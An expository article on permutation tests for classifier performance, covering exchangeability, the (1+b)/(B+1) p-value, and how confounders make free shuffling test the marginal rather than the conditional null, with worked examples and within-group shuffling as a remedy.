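# Permutation tests and confounding: why free shuffling gives a classifier the wrong baseline, and when outcomes are exchangeable

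## How a permutation test works and what it assumes

A permutation test assesses whether an apparent relationship in data could be due to chance. The analyst randomly rearranges part of the data many times and counts how often the rearranged data show a relationship at least as strong as the real one. Researchers in machine learning and computational biology use it to check classifiers because it works with any performance measure and needs no formula for how that measure behaves. It relies on one assumption, called exchangeability. This assumption fails in much ordinary data, most often because a third variable influences both variables in the relationship. The failure is easy to miss because the computation runs without error even when the assumption is false.

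### Classifiers, scores and p-values

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from examples by a computer, that predicts an outcome from the features of a case. For example, it might use measurements from a brain scan to predict whether a person has dementia. Many papers call the outcome the label. A score is a number that measures how well the predictions match the outcomes. The simplest is accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right. Another common score is AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

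Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 50 cases right. Someone flipping a coin for each case would do at least that well about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of skill. A significance test formalizes this reasoning. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is guessing, and the null distribution is the distribution of scores to expect if that hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as good as the observed one, here about 0.10. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and a test at the 5% level is valid if it makes that error at most 5% of the time.

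A textbook formula gives the null distribution for coin flips, but there is usually no reliable formula for a classifier trained on sixty patients with ten thousand features each. A permutation test instead builds the null distribution by shuffling the outcomes many times and repeating the analysis after each shuffle.

### The procedure

1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Shuffle the outcomes. Every case keeps its own features, and the computer deals the same outcome values out again in random order across the whole sample.
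3. Compute the score on the shuffled data, in the same way as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores. B is often 999 or 9,999.
5. Let b be the number of shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one. Then p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

This is free shuffling, the standard form of the test. Each shuffle preserves the features, their correlations, and the number of positive cases. It breaks any link between a case's outcome and everything else about the case, including its features.

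The 1s in the formula stand for the real data. If the null hypothesis is true, the real order of the outcomes is no more special than the B shuffled ones, so it belongs in the total. It also belongs in the numerator, because it ties with itself. Plenty of software has left the 1s out and reported b/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010) worked out the effect of this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under a true null, and without ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With 20 shuffles, a test that rejects when b/B is at most 0.05 rejects when b is 0 or 1. This happens 2 times in 21, so the error rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

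The discrepancy is negligible with 1,000 shuffles and a single test, but it becomes serious with many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero. With the 1s included, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting a p-value below 0.001 takes more than 999 shuffles.

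### Six items, by hand

Suppose that items 1, 2 and 3 in a set of six are positive, and that a fixed rule classifies exactly those three as positive. Its accuracy is 6 out of 6. The analyst can list all 20 ways of assigning three positives to six items, so random shuffles are unnecessary. (Six outcomes have 720 orderings, but swapping two positives or two negatives changes nothing, so each distinct labeling corresponds to 36 orderings.) The rule classifies items 1, 2 and 3 as positive under every labeling.

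| True positives among the rule's three picks | Accuracy | Number of labelings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 of 6 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 1 |

Only the real labeling, one of 20, matches the rule perfectly, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. The formula gives the same result, (1 + 0) / (19 + 1), because none of the 19 other labelings does as well. If the rule had picked items 1, 2 and 4, its accuracy would have been 4 of 6 and its p-value 10/20, which is no evidence.

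Six correct answers out of six only just reach the conventional threshold, which reflects how little evidence six items provide. If the analyst had used 999 random shuffles instead, about 50 would have matched the real labeling by chance, and p would have been about 0.051, above 0.05 in some runs and below it in others. Fisher described permutation tests in 1935 with full enumeration in mind, and Dwass introduced random selection in 1957. Because random shuffles can repeat the real order, the formula slightly overstates p, which makes the test slightly conservative. Phipson and Smyth put the excess at about 2% of the value when p is 0.05 and there are 1,000 possible distinct scores.

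### Retraining the classifier, or leaving it fixed

The rule in the example stayed the same when the outcomes were shuffled. Real classifiers learn from outcomes, so the analyst has to decide how much of the analysis to redo at step 3.

One option is to retrain the classifier on every shuffle. The score then reflects the entire training procedure, including feature selection, tuning and any cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). The p-value measures whether this procedure scores higher on the real data than on data in which features and outcomes are unrelated. Retraining this way requires B + 1 rounds of training.

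The other option is to train the classifier once and shuffle only the outcomes of the test cases. The classifier's predictions never change, so the whole test takes a fraction of a second. It tests whether this particular classifier's predictions carry information about the outcomes of these test cases. A low p-value therefore does not mean that the same method would work again on another training sample. The p-value may also be high only because this training run went badly or the test set was small.

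Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, consider both versions. They also ask how much power, the chance of detecting a real difference, an analyst loses by using a classifier's accuracy to test whether two groups differ instead of testing the difference directly. The analyst loses little when both groups are normally distributed with the same spread and the classifier is linear. In that case, the accuracy test's power improves with sample size at the best achievable rate, though a constant factor may be lost.

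An analyst can shuffle outcomes without retraining the classifier only if those outcomes played no part in training. For example, a flexible classifier might memorise its 100 training cases and score 100% on them even though the features are pure noise. If the analyst retrains it on each shuffle, it memorises the shuffled outcomes too, so every shuffled score is 100% and p is 1, which is the right answer. If the analyst instead keeps the trained classifier and shuffles the outcomes of the same 100 cases, its memorised predictions match only about half of them, and p takes its smallest possible value.

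The same choice arises in related methods. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) uses a test statistic whose weights are computed from one part of the data. One version of the test recomputes the weights after every shuffle, and the other shuffles only the data that aren't used to compute them. Both versions are valid at any sample size, and the second requires less computation.

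### Exchangeability

A permutation test assumes that the outcomes are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which loosely means that every order is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, the reordered sequence (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ).

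Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. The standard example is drawing without replacement. If an urn holds three red balls and three black ones and you draw all six, the second ball is red with probability 1/2 overall, but only 2/5 if the first was red, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because the order red, red, red, black, black, black has probability 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and so does every other order of three reds and three blacks. The 20 labelings of the six items above correspond to these 20 orders.

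A permutation test of a classifier needs more than exchangeable outcomes. In a random sample of patients, the diagnoses by themselves are exchangeable even if the scans predict them perfectly, because sick patients are no more likely to appear early in the sample than late. The test requires that permuting the outcomes while holding each case's features in place leaves the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged. If X stands for the features and Y for the outcomes, then (X₁, …, Xₙ, Y_σ(1), …, Y_σ(n)) must have the same distribution as (X₁, …, Xₙ, Y₁, …, Yₙ) for every permutation σ. This is true when the cases are independent draws from one population and the features have no relationship with the outcome. It is false when features and outcome are related, which is why the test can detect a relationship.

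### Why the test is valid

The proof is short. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give two versions, and the one below follows the second.

Let D be the data, T the score, and G the set of N permutations in use. Let gD be the data after permutation g has rearranged the outcomes. The null hypothesis must imply that gD has the same distribution as D for every g in G. G must also be a group, meaning that it contains the permutation that leaves everything in place, the inverse of each of its members, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The set of all permutations is a group.

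Suppose we compute all N scores T(gD) starting from D, then compute them again starting from hD, where h is any member of G. Because G is a group, "h first, then g" runs through every member of G as g does, so we get the same N numbers in a different order. These numbers, and any cutoff taken from them, therefore do not depend on which of the rearrangements was the real data.

Next, we pick h at random from G. Under the null hypothesis, D and hD have the same distribution, so T(D) and T(hD) are equally likely to exceed the cutoff. T(hD) is a random pick from the list of N numbers, so if at most 5% of the list lies above the cutoff, the chance that T(D) exceeds it is at most 5%.

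Without ties, the real score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to N under the null hypothesis. The test is then exact, meaning that its type I error rate equals the stated level whenever that level is a multiple of 1/N. Ties make the test conservative, so its error rate can fall below the stated level. With the six items, p can only be 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 or 1, so a test at the 10% level makes a type I error 5% of the time.

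The argument does not depend on the sample size, the kind of classifier or the distribution of the features. The same guarantee holds for B random shuffles as long as the real order is counted as one of the orderings. The shuffled data sets are not independent, because they share the same features and the same outcomes in different orders. Phipson and Smyth's derivation treats the shuffles much like independent simulations, and Hemerik and Goeman point out that it is incomplete because it leaves out the role of the permutation group.

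Several genomics studies used "balanced" permutations, which relabel exactly half of the cases as controls and half of the controls as cases. A balanced shuffle cancels any difference between the real cases and controls, including one that arose by chance, so the shuffled scores cluster too tightly around zero and chance differences can look significant. Balanced permutations do not form a mathematical group, and the resulting tests reject true null hypotheses too often. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) derives valid p-values for collections of permutations that do not form a group, but the ordinary p-value formula requires one.

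The proof does not require G to contain every permutation. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) states the result for any group of permutations that leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Shuffling only within strata relies on this, because it uses only some of the permutations.

### Where exchangeability comes from

There are two different reasons for believing that outcomes are exchangeable. The first is that an experimenter made them exchangeable by randomizing. In Fisher's tea experiment, a lady said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so the probability that she would pick out all four milk-first cups by luck was 1/70, and the probability of at least three was 17/70. Hemerik and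 Goeman (2019) stress in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that these figures hold even if the lady had a favourite pattern of answers, because the randomness came from the experimenter.

Their contrasting example, also from Fisher, is the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nationality was not randomly assigned, so shuffling the 200 heights is justified only if the men are random samples from their populations and the null hypothesis is that the two populations have identical distributions of height. Hemerik and Goeman reserve "randomization test" for cases like the tea experiment and "permutation test" for cases like the height comparison, but most authors use the terms interchangeably.

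Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, prefer the term "quasi-randomization test" for tests that do not rest on physical randomisation, and they illustrate the difference with two paired studies. In one, the experimenter forms pairs and tosses a coin within each to decide who gets which treatment. In the other, the researcher observes who got which treatment and pairs similar people afterwards. Swapping treatments within pairs involves the same computation and gives the same p-value in both. But in the second study, the p-value is only as reliable as the assumption that paired people are alike apart from the treatment, and someone may later discover a difference nobody had thought of.

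They also show how much the answers can differ in real data. In an Australian hospital trial, six wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services one at a time, a month apart, in a randomised order. The trial tested whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards, which was the only thing randomised, gave p = 0.083 for the unadjusted difference in log length of stay. Shuffling which ward each patient had visited, or which month, gave p-values that rounded to 0.0000. Part of the gap arises because six wards can be ordered in only 720 ways, which limits how small the first p-value can be. But the wards had different specialties, so swapping patients between them was hard to defend. The interval estimates from that swapping support this doubt, since the interval for the raw difference (0.30 to 0.42) does not overlap the one adjusted for ward (0.04 to 0.19).

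If a neuroscientist plays loud and soft sounds in random order and trains a classifier to tell from brain activity which one the subject heard, the randomisation justifies a permutation test, provided that the shuffles follow the same scheme. A study that trains a classifier to separate patients from healthy controls has no such justification, because the illness was not assigned at random. Its test depends on an assumption about how patients and controls came to be in the sample. Most classifier studies also rely on an assumption of this kind.

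### What free shuffling tests

The reference for permutation tests of classifiers is Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. Their Test 1 is the procedure above: shuffle the labels, retrain, compare. Its null hypothesis is that features and labels are independent, and they describe its purpose as finding out whether the classifier has found real class structure in the data. (Their Test 2 shuffles feature values among cases of the same class, to see whether the classifier makes use of dependencies between features. It is a different thing from shuffling within levels of a confounder, although both restrict the shuffle.)

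Test 1 is easy to pass. The documentation of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, cites Ojala and Garriga for the finding that the test gives low p-values even when the data contain only weak structure. For example, with 10,000 test cases, half of them positive, and a fixed classifier that calls half of them positive, shuffled accuracies scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. An accuracy of 51.5% is three standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value near 0.001, yet the classifier is useless for most purposes. A low p-value is evidence that some relationship exists between features and outcome, but one can infer little from it about how strong the relationship is and nothing about where it comes from.

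The second limitation is more troublesome. A confounder is a variable linked to both the features and the outcome, so it can make the two look related. Age is the obvious confounder in the dementia example, because brains change with age whether or not a person is ill, and older people are more likely to have dementia. A classifier could do well on such data by inferring age from the scan. Ai and Niu's main example comes from genetics. In experiments that perturb genes in single cells, a cell's batch and sequencing depth affect both which perturbation the instruments detect and how much gene activity they record. Even a control perturbation that targets nothing can then appear to have an effect.

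When there is a confounder, "features and outcome are unrelated" can mean two things. The marginal null is that they are unrelated across all cases, and the conditional null is that they are unrelated among cases with the same value of the confounder. If age is the confounder, for example, the conditional null is that a scan carries no information about the diagnosis among people of the same age. The marginal null can be false while the conditional null is true, and a researcher who wants to know whether scans reveal dementia rather than age cares about the conditional null. Ai and Niu use a slightly stronger marginal null, in which the shuffled variable is independent of the other variable and the confounders taken together, because their scores also use the confounders. Free shuffling is exact for the marginal null but generally invalid for the conditional null, because it breaks the link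 between diagnosis and age as well as the link between diagnosis and scan.

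## How free shuffling goes wrong when there is a confounder

An invented dataset of 400 people shows what happens when someone tests the marginal null but interprets the result as a test of the conditional null. Of the 400, 200 have a confounder, C, such as old age or a scan at a particular hospital. C is associated with both the outcome and the features. Among the 200 people with C, 160 have the disease, compared with 40 of the 200 without C. A classifier trained on other people labels 180 of the 200 people with C as positive and 180 of the 200 without C as negative.

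| | Positive answer, ill | Positive answer, healthy | Negative answer, ill | Negative answer, healthy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With C | 144 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 148 |
| Without C | 4 | 16 | 36 | 144 | 148 |
| Everyone | 148 | 52 | 52 | 148 | 296 |

Once you know whether a person has C, the classifier's answer doesn't help predict whether they are ill. Among people with C, 80% are ill whether the answer was positive (144 of 180) or negative (16 of 20). Among people without C, 20% are ill either way. The conditional null holds exactly in these data, yet the classifier is right for 296 of the 400 people, an accuracy of 74%.

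### Deriving the two null distributions

The classifier's answers stay put while the outcomes move, so the only random quantity in a shuffle is how many positive outcomes land on people with a positive answer. Call that number H. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls turn up in a handful drawn from an urn without replacement. With N people, K positive outcomes and n positive answers,

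mean of H = nK/N

variance of H = n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

In a free shuffle, N is 400 and both K and n are 200. The mean of H is 100 and its variance is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 200/399 = 25.06, so its standard deviation is 5.0. If H positive outcomes land on the 200 positive answers, the other 200 − H land on negative answers. That leaves H correct negative answers, so the total number of correct answers is 2H. This total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, so the null distribution of accuracy is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

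The real accuracy of 74% is 9.6 standard deviations above that centre. Fewer than one free shuffle in 10²⁰ reaches it, so an analyst who runs 9,999 shuffles will get p = 0.0001, the smallest value the formula allows. Zhou and Wright (2014), in *Hypothesis testing at the extremes*, give Fisher's exact test of a 2×2 table, where both variables are binary, as the extreme example of a permutation test. The calculation above is Fisher's test applied to the bottom row of the table.

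Now suppose we shuffle the outcomes separately in each group. In the group with C, we shuffle 160 positive outcomes among 200 people, 180 of whom have a positive answer. H has mean 144 and variance 180 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 20/199 = 2.89, and the number of correct answers is 2H − 140, which averages 148. In the group without C, we shuffle 40 positive outcomes among 200 people, 20 of whom have a positive answer. H has mean 4 and the same variance, and the number of correct answers is 2H + 140, which also averages 148.

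The two shuffles are independent, so their variances add. The total number of correct answers has a mean of 296, a variance of 4 × (2.89 + 2.89) = 23.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. As a share of the 400 people, the null distribution is centred on 74% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The real accuracy is also exactly 74%, so p is about 0.57.

### Why the baselines differ by 24 points

The two shuffles disagree because only the free one breaks the link between the outcome and C. In the real data, 160 of the ill people have C. After a free shuffle about 100 do, with a standard deviation of 5. The real figure is 12 standard deviations away, so in practice a free shuffle never produces a dataset in which C is as strongly associated with illness as it is in the real data. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling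 for confounders* that when two variables are related only through a third, uniformly shuffled data may have a very different distribution from the original, even though the conditional null is true.

Shuffling within groups leaves 160 ill people in one group and 40 in the other every time. Neuroscientists use the same method when an experiment varies several things at once. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, the researchers trained classifiers to read a task variable from neural activity. When they had balanced the trials for reward, they shuffled labels separately within correct and incorrect trials, so that the shuffle broke only the relationship they were testing.

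Covariance makes the accounting exact. Let X be the classifier's answer, Y the outcome and C the confounder, each coded 1 or 0. Then

Cov(X,Y) = (average covariance within the groups) + Cov(X,C) × Cov(Y,C) / Var(C)

The first term is the association that remains among people who are alike on C. The second is the association that arises because the groups differ in both their answers and their outcomes. In the dataset, Cov(X,C) is 180/400 − 0.25 = 0.20, Cov(Y,C) is 160/400 − 0.25 = 0.15, and Var(C) is 0.25. The between-group part is 0.20 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.12. The within-group part is 0, so the total is 0.12.

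Half of the answers and half of the outcomes are positive, so the share of people with a positive answer and a positive outcome is 0.25 + Cov(X,Y). The share with two negatives is the same. Accuracy is the sum of these shares, 0.5 + 2 × Cov(X,Y), which here is 0.5 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.74. Free shuffling sets both parts of the covariance to zero on average, which gives a baseline of 50%. The conditional null sets only the within-group part to zero, which gives a baseline of 74%.

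Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, proved that when outcomes are shuffled within groups, their covariance with the classifier's answers equals, on average, the between-group part of the original covariance. Within a group, each person is equally likely to receive any of the group's outcomes, so the average covariance between answers and shuffled outcomes is zero there. Shuffling doesn't change the group totals, so the between-group part stays the same.

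Chaibub Neto's theorem covers a confounder with any number of categories, but the product formula is exact only when there are two, or when the average answer or the average outcome is linear in the code for C. Take three equal groups coded 0, 1 and 2, in which 20%, 80% and 20% of people get a positive answer and the same percentages are ill. Cov(X,C) is zero, so the product is zero, but the differences between groups create a covariance of 0.08 between answer and outcome. In general, the between-group part of the covariance is the covariance of the group averages, and within-group shuffling preserves it for any number of groups.

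The same shift appears with other scores and with classifiers retrained on every shuffle. Chaibub Neto simulated a binary confounder, a disease and ten features, and measured performance by AUC. When the confounder had a correlation of 0.8 with the disease and both affected the features, the within-group null was centered near 0.9. The classifier's real AUC was about 0.98, far enough above the null to show that it had also picked up the disease. In a second simulation, the disease had no effect on the features and its correlation with the confounder was 0.6. The classifier's AUC was about 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it fell within the within-group null, with p = 0.59. When the confounder had no link to the disease, the null was centered at 0.5.

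### What the rejection is evidence against

Free shuffling correctly rejects the marginal null for the 400 people, because 74% of those with a positive answer are ill, compared with 26% of those with a negative one. The mistake is to take this rejection as evidence that the classifier detects the disease among people with the same value of C.

In Chaibub Neto's wording of the alternative hypothesis, a rejection means that the algorithm has learned the response "and/or the confounding signal". Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues made the same point earlier about a related procedure in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). To rank the features in a random forest, which combines many decision trees, analysts often shuffle one feature at a time and record how much accuracy falls. This shuffle tests the hypothesis that the feature is unrelated to both the outcome and the other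 features, so accuracy can fall because the feature is related to either one.

In their simulation, four of the twelve features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and one of those four had no effect on the outcome. The ordinary shuffle greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. Shuffling only among cases with similar values of the correlated features removed most of the excess.

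Confounding is one way a permutation test can correctly reject a hypothesis that isn't the one the user cares about. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) examines another, in which the user shuffles two samples to test whether their means differ. The shuffle is exact for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. If the means are equal but the variances and sample sizes are not, the test can reject far too often, and the user will conclude that the means differ. The user may even get the direction of a difference wrong. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) likewise warns that practitioners may draw unwarranted conclusions from a rejection.

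The evaluation in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) used permutation tests, confidence intervals, a calibration check and test samples that were absent from training. But the training set usually contained other samples from the same study and strain with the same label, so a classifier could score well by recognising where a sample came from. The safeguards could make a high score look convincing, but none of them tested for this.

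A classifier that identifies the laboratory makes biologically plausible errors, because a laboratory tends to study related conditions together. This classifier confused one Sprouty gene with another, for example, as a classifier sensitive to the shape of the specimens might also do. Nearly all its errors were between labels that shared a study and a strain.

### "Invalid" or "valid for another question"

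Statisticians describe free shuffling under confounding in two ways. Ai and Niu, like Berrett and colleagues, say that it fails for the conditional null. Others say that it works but tests a different hypothesis. The wording affects what a reader should conclude from a published p-value.

The case for calling free shuffling "invalid" rests on its type I error rate, which is defined only relative to a hypothesis. If that hypothesis is the conditional null, the error rate is how often free shuffling rejects the conditional null when it is true. It is true in a population with the proportions in the table. In samples of 400 from that population, accuracy averages about 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a free test at the 5% level rejects whenever accuracy exceeds about 54%. The test therefore rejects the conditional null in nearly every sample, rather than in 5% of them.

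More data make this worse, because the null distribution narrows as the sample grows while the confounder's contribution to accuracy stays the same. With only 40 people in the same proportions, an accuracy of 74% would lie 3 standard deviations above the mean of the free-shuffling null distribution, instead of 9.6. In a large enough study, even a weak confounder produces a tiny p-value.

Free shuffling can be called "valid for another question" because the marginal relationship is real and sometimes what people need. If a clinic draws its patients from the same population and has no record of C, the classifier will classify about 74% of them correctly, and the reason doesn't matter to the clinic. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) gives a clearer example. A company has two new screening tests for a disease and can afford to use only one. It should choose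 the one more strongly associated with the disease, which is a marginal comparison. If every patient already takes an established test and the company wants to add one of the new ones, it should compare what each adds to the established test, which is a conditional comparison. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, a letter about random forests, calls it "not outright wrong" to give high importance to a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one.

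Whether C is a confounder can depend on where the classifier will be used. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the outcome differs between the sample and the population of interest. Under that definition, if 80% of people with C and 20% of the rest are ill in the population too, C is not a confound, and 74% is a valid estimate of how the classifier will perform. In a population where half of each group is ill, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, because its predictions carry no information about the disease beyond C.

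The marginal answer is often unsatisfying because a prediction driven by the confound "may be misleading or useless", as Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) write in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*. The prediction is misleading if readers take it as evidence of a link between brain structure and the outcome when it only reflects age, and useless if it requires an expensive scan when the confounder is cheap to record. It may also stop working on a later dataset in which the confounder and the features are related differently.

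Both sides agree on every calculation, and their disagreement disappears once they specify which null hypothesis is being tested. In practice, the critics have the stronger case. A researcher who already knows that older people are more often ill, and that scans show age, has good reason to believe that the marginal null is false before running any test, so they learn very little from rejecting it. Papers that report such a test also usually draw conclusions about the disease, which requires testing the conditional null.

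### Changing the counts

The first dataset contained no real signal. Other versions have the same 400 people, with 160 ill in one group and 40 in the other, and differ only in the classifier's predictions.

| Version | Accuracy | Free null (centre, s.d.) | Distance above it | Within-group null (centre, s.d.) | Distance above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier follows C only | 74% | 50%, 2.5 points | 9.6 s.d. | 74%, 1.2 points | 0 |
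| Real signal added | 82% | 50%, 2.5 points | 12.8 s.d. | 74%, 1.2 points | 6.65 s.d. |
| Masked signal | 50% | 50%, 2.5 points | 0 | 38%, 1.8 points | 6.5 s.d. |
| Answer is C itself | 80% | 50%, 2.5 points | 12.0 s.d. | 80%, 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the classifier has real signal. It gives as many positive answers in each group as before, but more of them are correct. Among people with C, the four counts, in the order of the first table, become 152, 28, 8 and 12. Among people without C, they become 12, 8, 28 and 152. The classifier is now right about 328 people, or 82%. Both null distributions stay the same, because they depend only on the number of positive answers and positive outcomes in each group.

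Within-group shuffling detects the difference, since 82% lies 6.65 standard deviations above the mean of its null distribution. Free shuffling rejects the null in both versions, with the same p-value of 0.0001 from 9,999 shuffles. A reader who sees only that p-value can't tell whether the classifier detects the disease or C.

The centre of the within-group null doesn't reliably split the 32 points above guessing into 24 from the confounder and 8 from the disease. Chaibub Neto's 2018 paper proposed using it in this way, to measure how much of the confounding signal a classifier had learned. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) showed that this measure is biased whenever the disease affects the features. If C raises the risk of disease and the disease changes the features, the features will be associated with C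 even if C has no direct effect on them.

A classifier that does not use C shows the problem. It gives a positive answer to 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whether or not they have C, so its accuracy is 90%. Because more people with C are ill, it gives a positive answer to 148 people with C and 52 without. Cov(X,C) is therefore 0.12, the between-group part is 0.12 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.072, and the within-group null is centred on 64.4%. The 14.4 points above guessing come entirely from the classifier's skill at detecting the disease. The test of the conditional null is still sound, and 90% is far above 64.4%, but it is wrong to read the centre as "the confounder's share".

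### Signals that the confounder hides

A confounder can also make a useful classifier look useless. Suppose that a disease raises the level of a blood marker, while old age makes the disease more likely but lowers the marker. A classifier that applies the same cut-off to everybody will give too few positive answers to old people and too many to young people. For example, the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives could be 60, 0, 100 and 40 for old people, and 40, 100, 0 and 60 for young people.

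The classifier's answers carry a lot of information about illness within each group. Among people with C, all 60 who got a positive answer are ill, compared with 100 of the 140 who got a negative one. Among people without C, 40 of the 140 who got a positive answer are ill, compared with none of the 60 who got a negative one. But the classifier mostly gives negative answers in the group where illness is common and positive answers in the group where it is rare. It is therefore right about only 100 of the 200 people in each group, and its accuracy is 50%.

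Free shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.54 because the two parts of the covariance cancel. Cov(X,C) is now 60/400 − 0.25 = −0.10, so the between-group part is −0.10 × 0.15 / 0.25 = −0.06, and the within-group part is +0.06. Shuffling within groups removes the within-group part, so the null distribution is centered at 0.5 − 2 × 0.06 = 38%. By the formula used earlier, H has a variance of 6.75 in each group, so the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is 2 × √13.5 = 7.35, or 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. The real accuracy of 50% is 6.5 standard deviations above the center of this null distribution.

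The free baseline is too high here, but it was too low in the first dataset. The direction of the error depends on whether the classifier's answers and the outcome vary in the same direction across the groups. An analyst who assumes that confounding can only inflate a result will miss a finding like this one.

A milder form of masking occurs when the variable is related to the outcome but not to the features. Suppose the classifier gives 100 positive answers in each group and has an accuracy of 54%. Both nulls are centred on 50%, because the answers don't favour either group. But the within-group null has a standard deviation of 2.0 points instead of 2.5, since shuffling within groups keeps the difference in outcomes between groups fixed. The p-value is about 0.07 with free shuffling and about 0.03 within groups. Free shuffling is a valid test of the conditional null in this case, and its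 only drawback is lower power.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports almost the same pair of numbers from real data. The study compared students' results on mathematics problems that AI can easily answer with their results on problems it can't. When the researchers shuffled the "AI-susceptible" label across all problems, their main test of retention gave p = 0.056. When they shuffled it only among problems of similar baseline difficulty, p fell to 0.027, which they attribute to the smaller variance of the null distribution. They describe this stratified test as stricter, but here it made rejection easier.

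### When the confounder is an input

So far the classifier has had to infer C from the other features, but many studies include C among the inputs, along with age, sex or scan site. In the 400-person dataset, a classifier that uses only C and answers "ill" for each person who has it gets 160 people in each group right. Its accuracy is 80%, which is 12 standard deviations above the mean of the null distribution from free shuffling. If the analyst adds ten thousand scan features that are pure noise, and the trained model ignores them, it will also score 80%, and the result will be highly significant under free shuffling.

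Shuffling outcomes within groups leads to the opposite conclusion. The classifier predicts the same outcome for everyone in a group, so every such shuffle leaves its accuracy at exactly 80%, and the p-value is 1.

Putting C into a classifier doesn't adjust its accuracy for C, because the accuracy reflects what C and the scan features contribute together. Readers who know regression may expect this adjustment, because a regression coefficient isolates one feature's contribution. Berrett and colleagues note that in a generalized linear model, the coefficient on a feature is zero exactly when the feature and the outcome are unrelated given the other inputs.

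Personal characteristics can be strong predictors in clinical data. In the 2011 ADHD-200 Global Competition, teams tried to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans in a dataset of 973 participants. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) reported in *ADHD-200 Global Competition* that personal characteristics could predict diagnosis better than the scans.

A later study, *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data*, trained a classifier on the same collection without imaging, using only age, sex, handedness, two IQ variables and the scanning site. It reached 69.0% against a baseline of 55.0%. On a collection of autism data, a similar set of variables gave 59.6% against 51.6%. The automatic selection procedure kept the scanning site as an input in both cases, although site is not a symptom. A model that combined these variables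 with scans could score well above the baseline without using the scans, so a free permutation test of it would not show whether the scans helped.

Adding C to the inputs may not improve predictions on samples where C is unrelated to the target. Rao and colleagues trained models on samples in which the confound was related to the target and tested them on samples in which it wasn't. One experiment predicted a cognitive score from brain scans with gender as the confound, and the other predicted age with acquisition site as the confound. Across the two experiments, models that took the confound as an input were less accurate than models that ignored it. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the training sample being unrepresentative and the model's form never being exactly right, so the model is fitted mostly to the wrong cases.

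Chyzhyk and colleagues describe a simple check, which is to train a second model on the confounder alone and compare its accuracy with that of the full model. In the 400-person dataset, the second model would be 80% accurate, so the original classifier, at 74%, is less accurate than a prediction based only on asking people whether they have C. The check helps guard against using expensive measurements to detect something that is cheap to measure.

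Comparing a classifier's accuracy with the 80% that C alone achieves doesn't test the conditional null, though, and it can miss information the classifier has beyond C. Suppose a classifier gives the same number of positive answers in each group as the original and scores 78%. That is below 80% but 3.3 standard deviations above the within-group null of 74%, so its answers carry information about the disease among people with the same value of C.

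## Deciding whether free shuffling is valid for the data at hand

Whether free shuffling is valid depends on the classifier's purpose, because that determines which null hypothesis matters. If it is the conditional null, validity also depends on how the confounder is related to the features and the outcome, which depends on how people entered the sample.

### What the classifier is for

Under Rao and colleagues' definition, a variable is a confound only if its association with the outcome in the sample differs from the association among the people on whom the classifier will be used. The choice of null hypothesis therefore depends on whether the two associations match. If they do, a classifier that exploits the association will keep working, and the marginal null may be the right one to test.

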